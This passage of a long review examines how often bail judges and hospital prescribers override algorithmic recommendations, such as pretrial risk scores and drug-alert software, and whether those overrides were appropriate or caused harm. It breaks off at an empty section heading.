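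When the tool recommended release, 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. The area a judge represented and the judge's age and earlier occupation helped predict how often the judge followed these recommendations, but half of the variation could not be explained by anything the researchers knew about the judges. Defendants cannot choose their judge, so their chance of release depends partly on which judge they happen to get. The Abolitionist Law Center, a campaign group, had already reported in *Arrest and Cash Bail in Allegheny Cty* (2021) that the risk of money bail was nearly five times higher before one group of the county's judges than before another.

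Judges who departed from the advice often did so because they penalised criminal history and the grade of the charge more than the tool did, much as in New York. In a broader study of the same county, *Creating a Path Forward to Reduce Racial Disparities*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2023) found that 54% of Black people and 43% of white people received money bail or a hold without bail after an arrest. Differences in the grade and type of charge explained 36% of that gap, and differences in criminal history explained another 37%.

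In the 2024 study, judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many people as judges who followed them at a low rate. Recidivism rates did not differ between the two groups' defendants. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller where judges followed the recommendations more.

Cases in Pittsburgh reached judges at random, so both groups of judges saw similar defendants, which makes this conclusion much stronger. The comparison also covers all defendants, including those detained, so it doesn't require guessing what detained people would have done if released. If strict judges had been holding mostly dangerous people, their defendants as a whole should have committed fewer new offences, but they didn't.

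Random assignment does not show, however, that the tool made some judges more lenient. A judge who releases most defendants will agree with most recommendations to release, and so count as a high follower, even without reading them. The study therefore strongly supports the claim that the extra detention by Pittsburgh's stricter judges brought no visible gain in safety, but gives weaker support to the claim that the tool's advice made the other judges lenient. Anwar and colleagues add that the strict judges could follow the tool more often with no effect on public safety. That is reasonable as long as these judges would then release the kind of people their lenient colleagues already release. The study provides little evidence about the effects of releasing more people than the most lenient judges do.

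Another experiment in the same city is a reason for some caution. In *The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings*, Anwar, Bushway and Engberg gave defendants a public defender at their first bail hearing. The lawyers reduced money bail and detention, and their clients were no more likely to miss the next hearing, but rearrests for theft rose in the short term. Releasing more people can therefore increase rearrests even where comparisons between judges show no such effect, perhaps because having a lawyer changes the outcome for different defendants than having a more lenient judge does.

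### Where the advice is to detain

Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, studied 8,486 people who entered the jail of a large southeastern county in 2017 and 2018. The county used the PSA, and judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 53% of cases. Most departures were toward release. Judges released 3,635 people against advice to detain (55% of those recommendations) and detained 352 against advice to release (19%).

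The disagreement in this study is mostly between judges and cautious pretrial services officers, rather than between judges and a formula. The county's matrix, which turns PSA scores into conditions of release, has no option to detain. Officers could recommend detention themselves, and they did so for 78% of people, including 52% of those with the lowest possible score for missing court. The judges detained 39% of people.

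Because most departures were lenient, there is some record of what followed. Among released people whose cases had closed, 17% of those released against the recommendation were arrested again, compared with 7% of those released in line with it. The officers evidently had some sense of who was riskier. But once Bechtel and colleagues controlled for PSA scores, age and other characteristics, they found no significant link between departing from the recommendation and later misconduct. The comparison excludes about half of all cases, which were still open, and doesn't show how the detained people would have behaved if released.

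Pretrial officers also shape the advice in less visible ways. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's officers may formally override the tool's recommendation if they give the court a written reason, but some also told Riley about adjustments that leave no record. For instance, the tool includes a question on whether the person works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer counted any job that filled the time, taxed or not, because he thought the question was really about having a structured week. He may well have been right, but a judge who receives the score can't tell that an officer interpreted the question. If the judge then departs from the score, the records can look like a human overruling a machine, even though the score already included another human's judgment.

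In Virginia, an officer has to interview a defendant to produce a score, and pretrial staff suspected jail officers of reporting that defendants had refused just to avoid arranging interviews. A public defender told Riley that courts held a missing score against the client.

Another southeastern study, Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022), fits the New York pattern better. Judges in a large county that had adopted the Virginia tool agreed with it in less than half of cases, and usually departed towards something more punitive, often involving money bail. Some of the difference between these courts comes from what was recommended. When a tool recommends release for 88% of people, most possible departures are stricter, and when officers recommend detaining 78%, most are more lenient. But judges in New York's felony courts and in Bechtel's county also differ in which kind of advice they reject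 at a higher rate. The most likely explanation is that judges have their own idea of how many people to release, and depart in whichever direction brings them closer to that number.

### The reasons judges give

Court records cannot show why a judge departed from a recommendation, so researchers have interviewed judges. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts. Esthappan also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

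Many of these judges doubted that the scores measured the right things. Some thought the tools gave too little weight to a long juvenile record or certain gun charges, and too much to old convictions or a lack of education. Esthappan found that many judges used their own moral views of particular charges to decide when a score was legitimate, though such objections may also be predictions. This finding fits the 11% in New York's weapons cases better than any theory about missed court dates. Bechtel and colleagues describe other interviews in which judges did not fully understand the PSA and wanted to know more about the defendant's personal circumstances.

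Judges can also ignore a tool because they think it is useless, without any general aversion to algorithms. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports on interviews about the sentencing instrument Pennsylvania introduced in 2020, which judges there overwhelmingly ignored. Even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised this tool. The paper explains the judges' behaviour mainly by organisational factors, starting with counties' differing practices for the background reports judges receive before sentencing.

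Prosecutors also influence judges' decisions. In the courts Esthappan studied, a pretrial officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the public defender each ask for an outcome, and the judge decides, all within about five minutes. Goh and colleagues mention older New York research suggesting that prosecutors' requests strongly affect judges' decisions. Each borough has its own district attorney, so prosecutors' requests may explain much of the difference between the Bronx and Staten Island, but Goh and colleagues could not test this with their data.

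Another explanation is fear that a released person will commit a serious crime. Such a case may make the news, whereas nobody can identify a detained person who would have caused no trouble. The judges Esthappan studied were very conscious of public scrutiny and of how their decisions would reflect on them. Judges' behaviour gives these accounts some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges were more likely to be stricter than the scores after a prominent event such as the arrest of a released defendant for a violent crime. Albright uses Kentucky's bail recommendations to study how judges weigh the perceived consequences of their mistakes. Fear would explain why New York's judges are strictest about violent charges, but it does not explain why judges in the county Bechtel studied released thousands of people against written advice.

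Judges also cite scores selectively. Esthappan found that they invoked risk scores to justify punitive decisions that were otherwise difficult to defend. If that is common, hearing transcripts will make the tool look more influential than it is, because judges will cite a high score as a reason for detention but not mention a low score for someone they want to hold. The 96% alignment with advice against release in New York's violent felony cases could arise this way, or without the score playing any part.

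Judges report following pretrial recommendations far more often than court records show. In one national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. In Pittsburgh, only 22% of judges followed release recommendations more than 70% of the time. These figures cover different judges in different courts, and "often" is vague, but the gap is wide. Judges may remember agreements better, or may count the many easy cases they would have decided the same way without the tool. Interviews are good evidence of which reasons judges find respectable and what they misunderstand about a tool, but not of how often each reason affects decisions, because judges cannot observe what they would have decided without the score.

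Asking judges to talk through their decisions as they make them gives better evidence of their reasons. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) describes eight judges who did this while using the PSA. They first checked whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour and whether there was a flag for violence, then scanned the risk factors for anything unusual before turning to the recommendation. "I kind of pretty much disregarded the risk scores," one of them said. They did often defer to the recommendation, and one judge gave a reason that would not appear in court files, which was that someone had explicitly asked the judges during training to follow it so that researchers could evaluate whether the system worked.

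## Hospital records: how often clinicians override alerts, and whether reviewers agree

Hospital software logs each alert and what the prescriber did next, so studies of overrides in medicine can cover millions of cases. Override rates are mostly higher than in the courts. New York judges overrode about seven in ten recommendations to release people charged with violent felonies, while prescribers commonly override nine in ten alerts. Most of the medical research concerns drug orders. For a small share of the overrides, reviewers have checked the patient's chart to judge whether the prescriber was right.

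### Override rates by type of alert

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which covers 23 studies, gives average override rates from 46% to 96%. Both the rates and the reviewers' verdicts vary with the subject of the alert:

| Subject of the alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
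| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Drug or dose unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(The review's summary puts the low end for kidney alerts at 27%, but one of the studies it lists found 12%.)

The overall low of 46% comes from a study of a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers there overrode 73% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, so the lower figure presumably reflects the other kinds of alert the study counted. The 0% for interaction alerts comes from a study that graded only 15 such overrides.

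Newer figures are no lower. Another review found override rates of 55% to 98% across 34 studies of interaction alerts. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, cite a range of 44% to 97% for allergy alerts. At their own hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis.

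*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.4 million alerts at two Riyadh hospitals over two and a half years. Prescribers overrode 95.2% of them. Four in five alerts were warnings about duplicate drugs. For example, a nine-milligram dose of warfarin required combining tablets of different strengths, which could set off several duplicate warnings. The override rate was lower in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), where prescribers observed at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

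Two types of alert can have similar override rates but differ widely in how often those overrides are appropriate. In one outpatient study from the 23-study review, which covered 157,483 alerts on about two million orders, prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts. Reviewers read the charts for a sample of 600 overrides and judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. If the sample is typical, prescribers inappropriately overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

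### How reviewers grade an override

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined kidney-related drug alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. The software estimated each patient's kidney function from age, weight and a recent blood test, and warned when a drug or dose was unsuitable at that level. Over three years, prescribers overrode 3,221 of the 4,120 alerts (78.2%).

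The researchers could not read all 3,221 charts, so they sampled 300 overrides by prescribers who had each received more than 20 kidney alerts. Two hundred came from the 25 prescribers who overrode most often. After dropping 11 unusable cases, the researchers judged 85 of the remaining 289 (29.4%) appropriate. The sample covers only 35 of the 584 prescribers who received an alert, all of them with many alerts. The most frequent overriders did only slightly worse than the others, with 28% of their overrides judged appropriate against 32%.

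For each chart, the reviewers first checked whether kidney function had been poor throughout the past six months, then looked for evidence supporting the reason the prescriber had entered, and finally checked whether the patient had already tried a substitute drug. Most of the overrides they approved involved a temporary dip in kidney function or a value close to the drug's threshold.

The share of overrides judged appropriate can depend heavily on how they are sampled. In Riyadh, Alsaidan and colleagues judged 59% appropriate in a random pilot of 92, but 79.5% in the main sample of 307. The main sample included a similar number of each common type of alert, so duplicate-drug warnings made up only 37 of the 307, although they accounted for four fifths of all overrides. Weighting each type by its actual frequency would give about 87%. The reviewers also used the pilot to develop their criteria,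 so their standards may have shifted between the two samples.

Reviewers usually agree. The kappa scores in the 23-study review range from 0.79 to 0.97, far above those in the Seoul emergency department. But Cho and colleagues, whose score was 0.93, had revised their criteria until they agreed on more than 90% of a trial batch of 50 overrides. High agreement after that kind of preparation means the reviewers apply the same rules consistently, but the rules could still be too strict or too lenient.

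Hindsight is harder to deal with. Reviewers read the chart long after the order, when it may show that the patient's kidneys recovered or that the drug did harm, and knowing this can affect how they judge the original decision. The chart may also be incomplete. In the Boston practices, the reason clinicians gave most often for overriding a kidney alert was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and reviewers accepted only about a third of these overrides. They sometimes had trouble finding evidence of that tolerance in the chart, so some of the overrides they rejected may have been sound.

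### How appropriate overrides can hide lost warnings

Most of these studies grade only the overrides. Park and colleagues, in Seoul, also graded alerts that doctors followed, and found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. This rate may not hold for all alerts, because they deliberately sampled from the 20 medication alerts that doctors there overrode most often and left out interaction alerts. It is still useful for interpreting appropriateness rates.

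Suppose 73 of every 1,000 alerts are real warnings, and a clinician dismisses 90% of all alerts without reading any of them. The clinician overrides 900 alerts, of which about 834 are worthless and 66 are real warnings. Reviewers would judge 834 of the 900 overrides, or about 93%, appropriate. Yet the clinician has dismissed 66 of the 73 real warnings, and selectivity is zero because real and worthless alerts were equally likely to be dismissed.

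A colleague who reads the alerts and dismisses 95% of the worthless ones and 20% of the real ones would make about 881 + 15 = 896 overrides, of which 98% are appropriate. The colleague would dismiss 15 real warnings instead of 66, but the appropriateness rate would be only about five points higher. Even a clinician who dismissed all 73 real warnings, along with 827 worthless ones, would have an appropriateness rate of 92%.

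An appropriateness rate therefore means little unless we know what share of all alerts were irrelevant, because someone who dismisses alerts at random will match that share on average. In Seoul, 92.7% of the sampled alerts were irrelevant, and 95.8% of the overrides (340 of 355) were appropriate. Although these rates are close, the doctors were quite selective. They overrode 96% of the irrelevant alerts (340 of 354), but still overrode 54% of the relevant ones (15 of 28).

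The 42-point figure may be too high. There were only 28 relevant alerts, and the reviewers agreed only moderately about which ones those were. Part of their definition of relevance was that the alert had helped the doctor with the order, so alerts that doctors heeded were more likely to count as relevant. The software log is a poor guide here because it missed orders that doctors withdrew and then re-entered. From the log alone, doctors would seem not to have been selective, since 7.0% of the alerts recorded as overridden were relevant, against 7.7% of the rest.

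### Harm after overrides

The best evidence on harm comes from intensive care. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier study at the same hospital, Brigham and Women's in Boston, which found that adverse drug events (injuries caused by a medicine) were up to six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. In that study, prescribers in six intensive care units overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists graded 2,448 of the overrides and judged 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not see the grades, then looked for injuries among patients who had received the drug. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness made almost no difference.

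The sixfold figure is based on few events. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 of these were followed by an adverse event. The two rates imply that roughly 13 of the events followed inappropriate overrides and 43, about three quarters, followed overrides that the reviewers judged appropriate. The reviewers classed 52 of the 56 events as possible rather than definite effects of the drug. Thirty-six were a lengthened QT interval, a change on the heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. One patient had a cardiac arrest and later died, and the override may have contributed. The study followed patients only until they left hospital, which is too short to detect slow injuries such as muscle damage from some cholesterol drugs.

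The later study, on high-dose alerts, has a weaker result than its summary suggests. Prescribers overrode 93% of 1,525 alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of the overrides appropriate. Wong and colleagues report a fourfold higher risk of harm after inappropriate overrides, with a p-value below 0.001. This is based on 1 event among 20 inappropriate overrides that led to a dose and 10 among 791 appropriate ones. If the 11 events had been spread at random across all 811 overrides, at least one would have fallen in the group of 20 about a quarter of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

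A more reliable finding from the same data is that the prescriber's override is often not the last check. Patients received the drug after 63% of the appropriate overrides but only 13% of the inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues think that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught many of the errors in time. Some errors were obvious slips, such as an extra zero at the end of a dose.

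Other studies have found little harm. *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (Wong, Amato and Seger, 2017) identified seven adverse events among more than 47,000 overridden alerts, and they were more likely when the override was a mistake. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overridden alerts about drug pairs that should never be given together. At the large teaching hospital studied in *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

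None of these studies has a comparison group without alerts, so none measures how much harm the alerts prevented. Comparing inappropriate with appropriate overrides tests whether the reviewers' grades predict injuries, and in the larger intensive care study the grades did.

### The reasons prescribers enter

Many systems prompt clinicians for a reason when they override an alert. In the 23-study review, the most common answers were "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before". These could be good reasons, and a hospital could test the first by checking whether anyone ordered the monitoring.

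But clinicians probably enter many reasons just to get past the screen quickly. In Riyadh, prescribers left the reason unselected for 37.7% of overrides and chose "Physician Approved Override", which explains nothing, for another 43.4%. They typed their own text for 13,461 overrides, and 68% of these entries were meaningless strings such as "Gjgfh". Physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues informally that they often knew when a useless alert was coming and picked, for example, the default reason.

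Rarely used reasons can be more informative. In the Boston study of high doses, prescribers entered a reason for only 23% of overrides. They chose "Inaccurate warning" three times, and the reviewers agreed with all three. A prescriber who chooses an unusual reason has probably read the alert, and hospitals could use such entries to find faulty alerts.

### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many useless warnings stop paying attention to any of them. Some evidence supports this. In the Boston kidney study, the 544 prescribers who received 20 alerts or fewer had an average override rate of 70%, compared with 90.5% for the 40 who received more. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which prescribers paid less attention to each alert as the number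 of alerts per visit rose.

Frequent alerts may lead prescribers to override more, but the Boston figures could also arise because overriding produces more alerts. A prescriber who overrides a kidney alert keeps the patient on the drug, so the alert can appear again when the prescription needs renewing. About four in five of the overrides that Cho and colleagues compared by prescription type were for renewals.

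In Riyadh, outpatient prescribers received about 39 alerts per 100 drug orders and overrode 97.8% of them, while inpatient prescribers received 324 per 100 and overrode 93.6%. If alert volume were the main cause of overrides, the inpatient rate should be higher. The two groups saw different mixes of alerts, which may matter more than the total.

Researchers disagree about how to measure alert fatigue, and most have not tried to measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, examined 22 earlier systematic reviews of alerts. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues also note that earlier research found no consistent relationship between the number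 of alerts and the share that people accept.

One proposal is to measure fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after allowing for other influences, because an override rate cannot show whether prescribers are tired or using their judgment. If prescribers were worn out, they would dismiss every type of alert at a similar rate. If they dismiss some types far more than others, they may be misjudging which ones matter, and explaining the risk more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts. In the outpatient study, prescribers overrode 29% of duplicate-drug alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, which fits the second explanation. But nobody has yet tested the proposed measure, and it is expensive because reviewers must grade responses repeatedly.

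Interviews show another limit of override counts. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, spoke to 20 junior doctors at 10 Australian hospital sites. Some said they didn't notice alerts or used mental shortcuts to handle them, and worried about missing something important. Others said alerts took too much effort to interpret, leaving them frustrated and short of time. If a doctor struggles through a confusing alert and then complies, the log records a success. The doctors also said their fatigue varied with mood, type of shift and time of day, and an annual override rate averages out this variation.

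### Removing and refining alerts

Many alerts are easy to identify as useless. In the Boston study of high doses, 429 of the 1,418 overrides were for continuous infusions, and the reviewers approved of all but three of these. Many of the infusions followed the hospital's own dosing guidelines, but the software compared them with a commercial database that nobody had adjusted for intensive care. At the large teaching hospital, half of the very severe interaction alerts concerned two types of blood thinner. The software there caused some false alarms by checking for overlapping drugs over too long a period.

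Some alerts appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appears if they open the record before the pharmacist has finished part of the same task, so dismissing it is reasonable.

Suppressing allergy alerts could reduce the number of alerts the most, but it also carries risk. In Alabama, only 9.7% of allergy alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could therefore suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts. The lower figure is much safer, because in the other 18% of cases the patient had received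 the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and one of those doses may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't show that the drug is safe for the patient unless someone checks that no reaction followed.

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example deletes 800 of its 927 worthless alerts, leaving 200 alerts in all. If clinicians go on dismissing 90% without reading them, they still miss 66 of the 73 real warnings, and the share of appropriate overrides falls from 93% to about 64%. A hospital that tracked only that share would conclude that its clinicians had got worse. Pruning protects patients only if clinicians start to read the alerts that remain. Deleting a few real warnings by mistake does little harm as long as clinicians ignore nine in ten, since removing ten real warnings loses about one that someone would have heeded.

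There is some evidence that clinicians respond to changes in alert systems. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic hospital where prescribers received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital redesigned the system and cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. Acceptance can rise just because the worst alerts are gone, so this does not show that prescribers became more attentive to the important ones. Randomised trials of alerts can test this more directly.

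Brigham and Women's Hospital went the other way. In 2015 it replaced software that its staff had refined over many years with a commercial system, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. The 23-study review includes research on its intensive care units before and after the change:

| Subject of the alert | Old system: overridden | Old system: overrides judged appropriate | New system: overridden | New system: overrides judged appropriate |
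|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% | 94% | 84% | 83% |
| Interaction | 56% | 84% | 92% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 27% | 97% | 88% |
| Older patients | 87% | 57% | 2% | 14% |

Appropriateness rates can be misleading. In the kidney row, overrides went from mostly inappropriate to mostly appropriate, apparently because the alerts had become worse. Unlike the old system, the new one warned about routine doses of potassium and magnesium, so prescribers had many more useless alerts to dismiss correctly. The rate for older patients moved in the opposite direction, perhaps because the newer study counted only the strongest type of warning. The two studies also graded different selections of alerts, so the comparison is rough.

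Override rates can stay high even after designers remove some alerts. The designers of the Boston kidney software had already switched off warnings about mild kidney impairment, but prescribers still overrode 78% of the remaining alerts. Prescribers in Boston-area primary care overrode drug interaction alerts less often after similar screening. According to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, they accepted 40% of 24,849 such alerts. Reviewers judged 68% of a sample of the overrides appropriate, but the sample came only from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates.

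Clinicians seem most likely to accept alerts that depend on a fact about the individual patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 30% for patients with the most pronounced form of the trait and 39% for those with the milder form. Earlier use of such painkillers made a much larger difference. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken them before and about 4% for everyone else. They were taking the patient's history into account, though having taken a painkiller before does not guarantee that the next course will be safe.

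## Bail judges compared with the algorithm they overruled

Nobody grades judges' bail overrides the way a pharmacist can grade a doctor's override by rereading the chart. The nearest substitute is to compare the misconduct that followed judges' decisions with the misconduct that would have followed if the tool had decided. Angelova and colleagues did this for a large mid-Atlantic city in a 2023 working paper, which has the detailed figures, and published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main results. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and most did no better than random choice. The other 10% did better than the tool.

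### What the judges had in front of them

The city was one of the first in the United States to use a pretrial risk tool, and its judges have had scores since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016, when the city adopted a new version of the tool, and March 2020, when the pandemic ended the in-person interviews.

Before each hearing, the judge received a report with a recommendation and two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The tool recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants. It recommended release for everyone else, with or without check-ins by phone or in person.

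The report also gave the judge information that the tool ignored, including a description of the charges and the defendant's race, sex and address. Pretrial officers could recommend departing from the tool, and did so in 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. In one sample report, the tool recommended release with in-person check-ins for a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The officer recommended detention, saying that the defendant posed a threat to others, showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges.

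Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, the judge typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Defendants therefore had little chance to influence the decision, but the research benefits because the report contains most of what the judge knew.

### Counting the overrides

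Judges detained 3,784 of the 31,992 people the tool recommended releasing (12%) and released 3,142 of the 5,863 it recommended detaining (54%). Overall, they overrode 18% of recommendations. They were much more likely to reject a recommendation to detain, but they still made more harsh overrides than lenient ones because the tool recommended release far more often than detention.

The judges did pay attention to the advice. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Defendants just above and below that score pose similar risks, so the recommendation probably caused much of the drop.

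The study identifies overrides by whether the defendant got out of jail, whatever the judge ordered. This matters because 82% of the people released against advice to detain got out by paying money bail. Suppose a judge sets bail at $5,000 for two people, who must each pay 10% to leave. The tool recommended detention for the first, who has $500, and release for the second, who doesn't. The study would count the first order as a lenient override and the second as a harsh one, though the orders are identical. Angelova and colleagues follow earlier research in treating money bail as a decision to release or detain, so their comparison reflects both how judges assess risk and what defendants can afford.

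### The tool at each judge's release rate

Angelova and colleagues set the tool to release defendants at the same rate as each judge. To estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants, they drew a line through the results of strict and lenient judges and extended it to the point of full release. The judges worked rotating shifts, so whether a defendant got a strict or lenient judge was largely chance, and the researchers checked that both groups of judges saw similar defendants. They drew a separate line for each of nine cutoffs on the tool's more detailed score for new arrests.

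If the tool released the safest 69% of defendants, an estimated 11.5% of them would commit misconduct. That rate would rise to 13.0% if it released 80% of defendants, 13.8% at 84.5%, and 14.7% if it released everyone. Interpolating between these figures gives a rate of about 13.4% when the tool releases 82%. If a judge also released 82% of defendants and 16% of them committed misconduct, the judge's rate would be about 2.6 percentage points worse than the tool's.

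The researchers also compared each judge with a lottery. Releasing people at random would produce a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the same as releasing everyone, regardless of the share released. A judge whose released defendants have a higher rate did worse than random selection would have.

### The results

On average, defendant misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under judges' decisions than under the tool's at the same release rates. This gap is nearly five times its standard error of 0.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than the lottery.

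In the raw figures, 76% of judges did worse than the tool. The estimate is higher because it includes a statistical correction for noise, since many judges heard few cases. If most judges are truly a little worse than the tool, noise will make some of them look better than it. A different correction gave 92%.

The 10% of judges who beat the tool are about six people, and the standard error is six points, so the real share could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. Some evidence suggests that the differences between judges are not luck. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, a judge who did one point worse than the tool in the first half of their cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half. This consistency could come from lasting differences in skill or from some judges having unusual priorities.

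Angelova and colleagues trained a more sophisticated machine-learning model on the same facts. Its misconduct rate would have been 0.4 points lower than the existing tool's, and 95% of judges did worse than the model. In this city, ignoring a simple score reduced accuracy much more than using a simple score instead of a complex one.

### How far to trust the extended lines

The study's most striking claim, that the average judge does worse than a lottery, depends on a slope close to zero. A more lenient judge has to release riskier people, so misconduct should rise with the release rate. Among these 62 judges it fell slightly, by 0.05 points for each extra point of release, with a standard error of 0.08. The researchers' line therefore predicts a misconduct rate of only 14.7% if everyone were released, which is below the 15.9% among the people judges actually released. But the data are also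 consistent with a flat line, which would make the average judge equal to the lottery, or a slightly rising one, which would make the average judge better.

The researchers reran the analysis in many ways, and the two main claims held up differently:

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve in place of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
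| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |
| Other charges only | 81% | 80% |
| Defendants aged 25 or under | 84% | 30% |

The share of judges who did worse than the tool is high in every row. The share who did worse than a lottery ranges from 14% to 92%, so quoting the 69% without this range would be unwise. The working paper also estimates that the city could release about 1,950 more people a year and gain $58 million in earnings and benefits, with a lower misconduct rate than under the judges. That estimate assumes the city releases everyone, so it depends on the same slope.

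The study's summary figures allow a rough check on the comparison with the tool that needs no extended line. Judges released 28,208 of the people the tool recommended releasing, and about 14.4% of them committed misconduct. Judges detained the other 3,784. If *x* is the share of those 3,784 who would have committed misconduct, the tool's misconduct rate is

(28,208 × 14.4% + 3,784 × *x*) / 31,992

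Among the people judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The tool's rate reaches that level only if *x*, the share of people detained against its advice who would have committed misconduct if released, is about 27%. That is nearly as high as the 29% rate among people judges released against its advice to detain. The tool's cutoff releases slightly more people than the judges did, which if anything makes this test harder for the tool. Judges could have matched the tool only if they were very good at identifying dangerous people among those it rated safe.

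The researchers' line implies that *x* is about 9%, which seems too low given that the people judges detained against advice had 13 earlier arrests on average, compared with 7 for those released in line with it, and half of them were on probation or parole. Raising the tool's estimated rate by one standard error, from 13.8% to 14.6%, would raise *x* to 16%. If *x* were 20%, the judges would be less than one percentage point worse than the tool. Most judges therefore probably did worse than the tool, but the true gap may well be smaller than 2.4 points.

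### Other aims and other outcomes

Even judges who may legally consider only the risk of misconduct could care more about some kinds than others. When the researchers weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool.

Judges might also accept more misconduct to treat racial groups more equally. The researchers estimated how much more often each judge released white defendants than non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Only about a third of judges had a smaller gap than the tool. The judges who predicted best also tended to have smaller gaps, but this link disappeared when the researchers used how much better or worse each judge predicted than the tool, instead of sorting judges into two groups.

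Mercy towards a particular group, such as the young, is also a weak explanation, since at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool within every category of race, age, education and charge that the researchers tested. The overrides don't look especially merciful either. Among people the tool recommended releasing, 13% of those who stayed in jail were homeless, compared with 3% of those who were released.

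The choice of outcome is a more serious limit. Among released people who committed misconduct, 74% had only a new arrest, 17% had only missed court and 9% had done both. The results therefore mostly reflect arrests, which policing distorts. Violent arrests should be less distorted, and 94% of judges did worse than the tool on that measure, which is reassuring. On missed court dates, which courts record directly, the figure drops to 76%. But the researchers ranked defendants by their score for new arrests, because only that score triggers a recommendation to detain, so the tool was badly set up for this test.

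### What the better judges did differently

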